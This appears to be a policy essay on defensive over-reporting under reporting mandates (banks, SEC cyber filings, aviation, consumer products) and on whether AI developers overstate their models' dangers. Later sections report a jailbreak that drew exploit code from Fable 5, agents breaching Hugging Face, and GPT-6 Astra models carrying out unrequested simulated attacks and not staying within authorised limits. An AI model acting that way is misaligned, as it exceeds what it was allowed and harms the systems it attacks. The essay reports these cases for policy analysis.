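FinCEN officials suspected that banks were filing reports to protect themselves. In 2005 they wrote that banks increasingly thought the way to avoid trouble was "to file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The figures fit the theory, but a few yearly totals from one country fit several other theories too. Prosecutors may have turned to different crimes after the September 2001 attacks. They may also have charged launderers with the drug dealing or fraud behind the money, and Takáts counts only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. FinCEN didn't begin fining banks for unfiled reports until 2002, so those fines can't explain why prosecutions had started to fall three years earlier. Takáts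 also had no comparison group of banks that weren't under this pressure, and so couldn't tell what banks would have filed without it.

### Italian banks after an inspection

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used a comparison group in its study of 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of the banks, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary steps, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine.

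The visited banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before their inspection and 40 after it, but this comparison is misleading because larger banks supply more of the "after" figures. Gara and colleagues therefore took each visited bank's change from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, and subtracted the change at unvisited banks over the same period. If reports rose from 20 to 25 at a visited bank and from 20 to 21 at unvisited banks, the estimated effect would be four reports. They also gave more weight to unvisited banks that resembled the visited ones in size, region and past reporting.

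By this method, an inspection raised a bank's filings by about 3.6 reports a quarter, or 18%. Most of the increase came from banks that the authorities disciplined. Banks that passed their inspection hardly changed what they did.

The Italian anti-money-laundering authority uses an algorithm and its analysts' judgement to rate the risk in every report from 0 to 5. Inspected banks sent 1.7 more reports a quarter with a rating of at least 3, and 1.6 more with a lower rating. If inspections had made banks report needlessly, most of the extra reports would have received low ratings. The high-rated share rose by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a large drop in quality is unlikely.

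Banks also rate their own reports from 1 to 5. On average, they gave high ratings to about 65% of them, while the authority gave high ratings to about 50%. After an inspection, the share that banks rated high rose by 7 points. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have improved their checks and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transfers, or that they may have wanted to look more diligent than they were. The second explanation would be a mild form of strategic overstatement, aimed at a supervisor. But the difference between the rises of 7 and 3 points is small enough to be due to chance.

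The study's main weakness is that the authorities chose which banks to inspect. Weighting can correct for size or region, but not for something nobody recorded, such as a new manager who was already tightening a bank's checks when the inspectors arrived. The main comparison also stops one quarter after the visit. Two of the four authors worked for the authority that receives and rates the reports, and the other two worked for the central bank, which also inspects banks.

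### Italy's change of rules in 2009

In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) came to a gloomier conclusion about Italy. In 2009 the country stopped relying on fixed criteria for suspicion and asked banks to use their own knowledge of their customers, which lawmakers hoped would reduce pointless reports. Across Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, reports grew faster than banking business and kept rising relative to the number of recorded crimes such as drug trafficking and fraud. The researchers took this as a sign that banks were demanding less evidence before they filed.

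To judge the quality of the reports, they looked at how many the authority dismissed after analysing them. They also tracked how many it had not analysed.

| Year | Reports not analysed, as a share of those received | Reports dismissed, as a share of those analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% |

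Dismissals nearly tripled in the year of the change, but by 2011 they had fallen below the 2008 level, even though banks were filing more reports than ever. The initial rise looks like over-reporting. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the later fall to a new computer system at the authority, which also grew from 97 to 121 employees. Faster processing would explain why the backlog disappeared, but not why analysts dismissed a smaller share of the reports they analysed, unless the new system also changed how they decided what to dismiss.

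The rest of the argument is weaker. The researchers calculated their measure of how much evidence banks demanded before reporting from the number of reports filed, so its correlation with reporting is partly a result of the calculation. More reports per crime could equally mean that banks had become better at spotting launderers. The researchers also infer from their theoretical model that banks missed fewer real cases, but they had no data on missed cases. They placed Italy in that model using two correlations that they describe as negative, but one is positive in their published table.

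### Why the studies disagree about quality

If a report about a transfer that looked criminal reached the police but led to no charge, Gara and colleagues would probably count it as good because the authority would have rated it highly. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues would count it as acceptable because nobody dismissed it. In Takáts's figures it would look wasted, because it would add to the number of reports but not to the number of prosecutions. None of these measures shows whether the customer was laundering money.

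The two Italian studies also cover different events. A new national rule confused every bank at once, which plausibly led to a surge of poor reports while banks learned it. The inspections of 2012 and 2013 came when dismissals were already back below their old level, and the inspections mostly affected banks that supervisors had caught doing too little. A bank that has been ignoring suspicious transfers still has many good reports to file. Both results are compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point and then worsens it.

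The study of inspections deserves more weight because it has a comparison group and a quality rating for each report. But it can't show what a tenfold increase in fines would do, and the crying-wolf theory is mainly about fines that large.

The style of supervision may matter as well as its severity. Gara and colleagues describe a comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden of the United States and the Netherlands, which both replaced fixed reporting criteria with banks' judgement. Reports became more informative only in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks. In the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh sanctions, banks filed more reports. Two countries are too few to tell how much of the difference came from supervision.

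### Millions of reports and the share that investigators use

US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives a total of 4.8 million for 2025. Civil penalties exceeded $1.3 billion that year, yet filings rose by only about 2%. One year is weak evidence about whether penalties increase reporting, and banks that already report nearly every doubtful transfer may have few left to add.

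The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the 2024 reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), which works out at an average of more than 200,000 each. Having few filers therefore doesn't guarantee a manageable number of reports.

Statistics on how investigators use the reports can give opposite impressions. Nearly 80% of the US tax authority's criminal investigations had a main subject who appeared in a suspicious activity report, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. At the FBI, about 15% of active investigations in 2023 were directly linked to bank reports, which here include routine reports of large cash transactions, according to RegReport's *In '23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to* (2024).

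These are shares of investigations, so they don't measure how many reports were useful. If an agency ran 3,000 investigations and 80% of them drew on ten reports each, it would use 24,000 reports, or about half a percent of 4.7 million.

The only estimate here of the share of useful reports comes from interviews that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, held in 2017 with current and former heads of the national agencies that receive these reports. They consistently said that 80% to 90% of the reports had no operational value to active investigations, according to Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*. These officials know the system well, but they were estimating, and they weren't asked about reports that become useful years later when the police start to investigate someone. A low rate of use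 also doesn't prove defensive filing, because a bank may report a transfer on good grounds and the police may have nobody free to look into it.

Hardy, a lawyer who writes about money laundering, thinks the growth in American filings reflects both better detection and defensive filing. The RUSI study also found that banks had received little useful feedback from public agencies, so even a bank that wanted to file fewer and better reports couldn't easily learn which ones to drop.

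### Cyber incidents under the wrong heading

Companies also filed defensively, on a much smaller scale, under an American rule on cyberattacks. Since 18 December 2023, publicly traded companies have had to tell investors about any "material" cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They must report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events, within four business days of deciding that it is material.

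About a dozen companies reported cybersecurity incidents under that heading in the first months. Some had not yet confirmed any material effect on their business, and others later concluded that there had been none, according to Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. The article says companies were confused about when the duty began and feared that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would fault them for reporting late. The deadline ran only from when a company decided that an incident was material, so many of these companies could have waited.

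On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, the head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. He suggested reporting others under a different item, such as Item 8.01, "Other Events", to avoid confusing investors, according to JD Supra's *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Item 1.05*. He did not ban voluntary filings under Item 1.05, because the rule doesn't expressly prohibit them, but SEC staff followed up with letters to companies that had used it, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Gerding also reminded companies that they still had to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident was material, according to the text of his statement in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024).

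Companies responded by using the mandatory heading, Item 1.05, less often. By 22 May 2024, 17 companies had used Item 1.05 and 7 had used another heading, according to a law firm's count in *Cyber Incidents* (2024). Of the 41 companies that disclosed an incident from April 2024 onwards, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used Item 8.01, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. Item 1.05's share therefore fell from about 71% to about 37%. The two counts overlap for several weeks before Gerding's statement, which probably makes the change look smaller than it was.

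The numbers are small, and companies might have learned to use the right heading on their own. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported in either period. Still, the timing makes the statement a likely cause, and the SEC got this result without fining anyone for filing too much. Some of the problem remained. Greenberg Traurig found that companies that later amended their filings, under either heading, typically concluded that the incident had no material impact.

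These companies had little reason to exaggerate, since publicly announcing a breach tends to worry customers and shareholders. They filed early because they feared the regulator more than the publicity. If Merrow's lawyer had only one form, headed "dangerous capability", he would probably file early too.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing a report, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation involved no crime or accident.

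NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year on average, according to Wei and Heim. They write that it regularly identifies hazards and has produced information that no other source had. This is good evidence that protecting reporters brings in reports, but weaker evidence about how accurate those reports are, because outsiders can't check an account with the pilot once NASA has removed the names.

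Pilots who file a report get the same protection for a minor altitude error as for a near-collision. This encourages them to file often without rewarding exaggeration. A legal shield for AI developers could be easier to abuse, because a developer that hopes to influence new rules would gain more from a more frightening report.

The railway regulator copied the system and had much less success. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing information, and AI workers have almost no unions, while unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

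### "When in doubt, report"

Federal law on consumer products takes the opposite approach, with a mandatory duty and a low threshold. A company that makes, imports, distributes or sells a product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company isn't sure, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate. The commission advises companies, "when in doubt, report".

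The wording resembles the "could" in Moran's bill, and the incentives also favor reporting. A company can pay millions of dollars for reporting late but pays nothing for a report that proves unnecessary. It may also deny in the report that its product is defective. Merrow's chief scientist would probably like that option, because he could hand over the trial results without endorsing an alarming conclusion.

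The commission announces a few hundred recalls in a typical year. The law keeps most company reports confidential unless the commission takes action or the company agrees to a remedy. Outsiders therefore cannot count the reports that led to neither, and it is unclear whether the low threshold produces many of them.

Companies may avoid filing careless reports because a report can lead to an expensive recall. Under the commission's Fast Track programme, a company that reports a problem and promptly starts a recall can avoid a formal preliminary finding that its product is hazardous, but it has to pay for the recall.

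A low threshold may also be more useful for toasters than for AI models, because evidence about a faulty toaster is scattered. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Companies therefore hold complaints that officials would not otherwise see. Each company may also know of only a few accidents, which become alarming once officials add them together. By contrast, Merrow already has all the results of its own trial.

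### Companies that found reasons not to report

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They wanted to learn how to design reporting systems for AI incidents, so they didn't measure how many reports were exaggerated. In nearly all their examples of misconduct, companies failed to report problems.

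Some state laws that require companies to report data breaches exempted encrypted data, on the assumption that a thief couldn't read it. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari. Kesari also found that a duty to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. These results are unusually direct evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm, although victims can complain only about thefts they notice.

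Carmakers also exploited vague wording. When the American road safety regulator didn't make clear which documents about defects they had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same defect. Vague wording therefore led carmakers to report too little, while listed companies filed too much. This may be because a recall costs a carmaker far more than an unnecessary filing costs a company that hackers have already attacked.

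In healthcare, a low reporting threshold brings in mostly reports of harmless events. At one hospital, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Safety researchers value such reports because near misses reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. A regulator that counted only reports of injuries as useful would wrongly conclude that the staff were raising false alarms.

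Other industries can also compare several accounts of the same event. One researcher estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. The control tower or the mechanics could contradict a pilot who invented a collision, whereas Merrow's trial had no outside witnesses.

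### What carries over to AI developers

The best-supported lesson for AI is that companies file more reports once they expect a regulator to punish them for not reporting. Italian banks did so within a quarter of being inspected, and listed companies did so before the SEC had punished anyone under its new rule. If California fined one developer for an unreported incident, the others would probably start reporting doubtful cases soon afterwards. It is harder to predict whether the average report would get worse, since even the studies of banks disagree about that.

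These industries provide almost no evidence about strategic overstatement, because companies in them rarely stood to gain from sounding alarming. A bank gains nothing when its customer looks like a criminal, and a toy company that calls its own product deadly can expect a recall. The closest example is Italian banks' higher ratings of their own reports, but those ratings may have been sincere. The lack of examples is therefore not reassuring for AI, where some developers might gain from sounding alarming.

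The bank studies will also be hard to repeat for AI. Suppose an agency received 60 reports a year, the most expected under the American proposal of 2024, and a new fine cut the share that were well founded from 50% to 40%. Even if the agency could check every report perfectly, it would need about 380 reports from before the fine and 380 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Collecting each set would take more than six years, and by the end the models, the tests and probably the law would have changed several times.

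Banks' experience is more relevant to reporting near misses than to reporting capabilities. Banks file so many reports because they handle enormous numbers of transfers, any of which could be suspicious. Developers that run thousands of agents are in a similar position, so a broad duty to report near misses could produce more reports than an agency could review, even if only five companies had to comply.

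## What developers announced about their models and what followed

Banks and toy companies had little to gain from sounding alarming, so their filings are weak evidence of how a business that might gain from it would report. AI developers have warned about their own products since 2019. Reports to governments stay largely confidential, so these public warnings are the closest substitute for a public record of capability reports. They differ from the filings a reporting law would produce because developers made nearly all of them voluntarily, in public, and often on the day they launched the product.

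### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a research paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version. The samples were fluent, but OpenAI had not measured whether a propagandist would do better with GPT-2 than with low-paid human writers. No law required OpenAI to issue a warning. It called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

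OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two graduate students had by then rebuilt the largest version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so holding it back had delayed others' access to such a model by roughly six months. OpenAI received a lot of press coverage and some scorn from researchers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced the investment.

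Critics now cite GPT-2 as the first false alarm. The description fits the outcome, since the model did not lead to the feared flood of fake text. But it is less fair to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating, because the company had claimed only that misuse was possible and had said how unsure it was.

### Two precautionary designations in 2025

Anthropic grades the precautions around its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, though it didn't claim that the model had the capability. Its evidence included a small trial in which people using the model scored 63% on average for a written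 plan to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

OpenAI did much the same in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs software by itself. It treated the product as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this.

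No law required either label, and each company applied its own policy. Each released its product on the day it announced the label, so neither lost sales to a delay. Both did spend money on safeguards. They ran filters on requests and answers, which use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, and Anthropic also strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

Both labels resemble the weaker of Merrow's two possible reports, the "cannot rule out" version, which no later trial can prove wrong. An official could only have checked whether the evidence left as much doubt as the company described, and would have needed figures like the two Anthropic published to do so.

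### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic's next major warning was much more definite. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* recounts that the company said Claude Mythos Preview had found severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser", including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Anthropic announced that it would not release the model publicly, and offered access to a few dozen organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

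This claim was easier to check than an uplift result, because a browser's maker can tell whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic described some of the flaws after the software's makers had fixed them. Outsiders still couldn't tell how much human help the model had needed or how many false leads it had produced.

California's law was in force by then, but it contains no duty to report a dangerous capability, and Axios noted that no regulator had required Anthropic to restrict the release. The company gave up revenue from selling the model to the public. Its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April, according to Axios. Most of that growth came before the announcement, which counts against critics' claim that fear caused it.

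Demand for Mythos itself is better evidence that Anthropic gained from its warning. Companies around the world clamoured for access after the warning, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story based largely on two anonymous White House officials. Whether or not Anthropic intended the warning as a sales pitch, a bank that hears a model can break into nearly everything has an obvious reason to want it before attackers get it.

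### One biological threshold reached, another not

Anthropic's policy also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage. Anthropic has said that its recent models reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published with those models on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

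A company that only wanted to frighten people could have claimed that its model reached the higher threshold, CB-2, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. But that finding would probably have forced Anthropic to add safeguards and postpone a launch, so it also had a commercial reason not to claim it. The statement is evidence that developers don't always claim as much danger as they can. It is weaker evidence that they assess the danger correctly, because Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results.

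### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

Three days after that launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that catch risky requests about hacking or biology and send them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and was released only to trusted partners.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides also quarrelled over who had access to Mythos Preview. According to The Spokesman-Review, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials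 suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly cut off its access. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency then wanted export controls, but others in the administration argued against them. A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company hadn't withheld any partner's name and had heard no threat of export controls until 12 June.

The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models,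 including those from other companies. Politico's sources said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*.

The two sides also disagree about what happened over the next 24 hours. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no warning of any national security concern before officials gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

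Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do freely. Anthropic needed a licence to give the two models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models over the internet and the export rules don't control remote access, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of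 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to giving the model one program's code and telling it to fix whatever was wrong. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

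### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. These results come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic has the most to gain from them. But several of the models belong to other companies, and anyone with the prompts could repeat the test.

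More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, was the first to sign. He told the Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty."

Anthropic's test supplied the comparison group that Amazon's findings lacked. It isn't public whether officials made such a comparison before they acted. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models still on sale had the ability that worried him, and what would persuade him to withdraw the order.

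At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that issues such letters, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the evaluation came from another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order. The government may also have had secret information. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it couldn't establish why they thought so. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company.

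### How the order ended and what it cost

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The group included about 100 organisations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day.

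Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already available, which critics thought the officials had failed to consider.

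NDTV Profit (2026) called the shutdown commercially costly but gave no figure. All of Anthropic's sales over 18 days would come to about $1.5 billion at April's rate of $30 billion a year. The loss was probably a small part of that, because the two models had been on sale for only three days and many customers could fall back on older ones. Investors' confidence mattered more, because Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that the low end of the forecasting company's range for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion after the order, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls were gone. Its central estimate hardly moved. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that the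 lasting cost was small.

Competitors were also affected. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA. The industry analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. The law firm Spencer Fane treats the underlying policy questions as open in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

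### Whether Anthropic's own warnings brought on the order

One possible reading of the affair is that Anthropic was punished for its own publicity. It had spent two months explaining that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public, and officials then believed that the public had found a way to access them. Eight other models could produce the same demonstration, but officials acted against none of them, which suggests that the demonstration alone was not what alarmed them. Anthropic's warnings also created the demand that led to the longer list of recipients and to the quarrel that first made officials consider export controls.

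But each of these facts has another explanation. Officials may have feared that the jailbreak would unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had, even if Amazon's examples didn't show any. They also distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to its warnings, mainly its dispute with the Pentagon, and might have responded the same way to a company that had crossed them but given fewer warnings. And the report that set off these events came from Amazon and concerned Anthropic's safeguards, which Anthropic had praised, rather than the model's abilities, which it had warned about.

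The order therefore shows that a developer can lose its best product within hours over perceived danger, though not that the developer's own warning was to blame. The risk of such a loss may be enough to make Merrow's lawyer wary of filing. If he thinks there is even a 2% chance that a report will lead to a shutdown costing the company $100 million, the expected cost of filing rises by $2 million, which equals the entire cost assumed in the filing rule.

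### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI issued its most serious warning two months after the order. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. The 2025 version of that policy reserved this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026).

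No American law required OpenAI to announce either finding. But since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so OpenAI wasn't entirely free to ignore its own policy. These labels therefore carry a little more legal weight than those of 2025.

After the first announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It is unclear how much of this was due to the Critical label, since OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July. On 3 September, two days after it gave the model the Critical label, the most alarming in its policy, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking,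 and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

Some of what OpenAI did next would suit a company that wanted to profit from alarm. On 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation, and at the end of the month Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But OpenAI also shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which would not suit such a company. It did so because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

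### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

*The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) cites a Ringer article on Mythos Preview in which Brian Phillips wrote that the industry had made "wildly overwrought claims" from the beginning and had called products too dangerous to release before. Olson thinks the strategy of making such claims has worked brilliantly, and that executives switched from talking about human extinction to talking about lost jobs once the first fear had grown stale. Quanta Magazine points out that companies publish system cards voluntarily, although readers may mistake them for compulsory safety labels like the list of side effects in a drug advertisement.

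A second group of critics focuses more on the law. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government license trusted developers, Emad Mostaque, who then ran the rival Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat". The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* similarly argues that hurried rules would favour large companies and stifle small and open-source ones. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies, which he argues flood the debate with risks that may arise in the future, with cigarette companies, which from 1953 answered bad news about smoking by calling for more research.

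The charge that developers overstate their models' dangers is strongest if we suppose that every executive involved is sincere. A warning about an unreleased model still makes the model look powerful, at a time when nobody outside the company can compare it with its rivals. Restricting access makes the model scarce and gives the company a reason to approach the world's largest banks and software makers. If legislators respond, they will ask the company what the rules should say, and it will honestly recommend precautions that it already takes and smaller competitors can't afford. The company can be wrong about the danger for years without losing anything, so it has little reason to check carefully whether its alarm is justified.

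The two groups of critics, and sometimes members of the same group, make opposite predictions. Warnings should lead to few rules if they are a defence against regulation, as Kayser-Bril argues, but to strict rules if they are a way of getting licences. Both explanations could be true of different companies, but a theory that fits either outcome is hard to test.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, an alarming press release isn't capture by itself, and neither is a rule that companies wanted and that benefits the public. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that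 industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, but most didn't think that capture had already occurred in the United States. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers attend to, which a well-timed warning might do. Wei and colleagues also warn that some people who complain of capture have interests of their own. Mostaque had such an interest, because he sold open models, which a licence would have burdened.

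### Outside corroboration, costs and restraint

The best answer to the charge is that outsiders have confirmed some of the claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, placed Mythos Preview at the limit of what its tasks could measure. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra, with its filters off, carried out unrequested attacks in simulation far more often than OpenAI's previous model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Tests like these would expose an invented danger but might not expose an exaggerated one, since a model can be better at hacking than any before it and still fall well short of the company's description. Outsiders have also confirmed much less about biology, where nobody can safely test the final claim.

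Developers also point to what they have given up to be cautious. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It set its filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which it admits hurts it with customers. But a filter that stops misuse also protects the company from blame, and a restricted release can be a profitable way to launch an expensive product. Such measures are good evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a company with no fear of its model would have avoided them.

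The political damage may turn out to be larger. In September Axios described AI companies as close to panic about public opinion. Their worst case was losing control of the politics entirely, with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned after four months at the company with a warning that drew 142 million views on X, and senators from Bernie Sanders to Ted Cruz were voicing alarm. If a company had planned to frighten legislators into passing a mild and convenient law, it would have found the plan hard to control.

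The third reply is that developers sometimes say a threshold has not been reached, as Anthropic did with CB-2. This reply is somewhat persuasive, for the reasons given above, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic had lost something by saying so.

### Why these cases can't settle motive

Each announcement came with possible gains and with real losses, and often the same decision produced both.

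| Announcement | Possible gain | Cost or loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Press attention | Nine months' delay; criticism from researchers |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | A reputation for both power and care | Safeguards; refusals of harmless requests |
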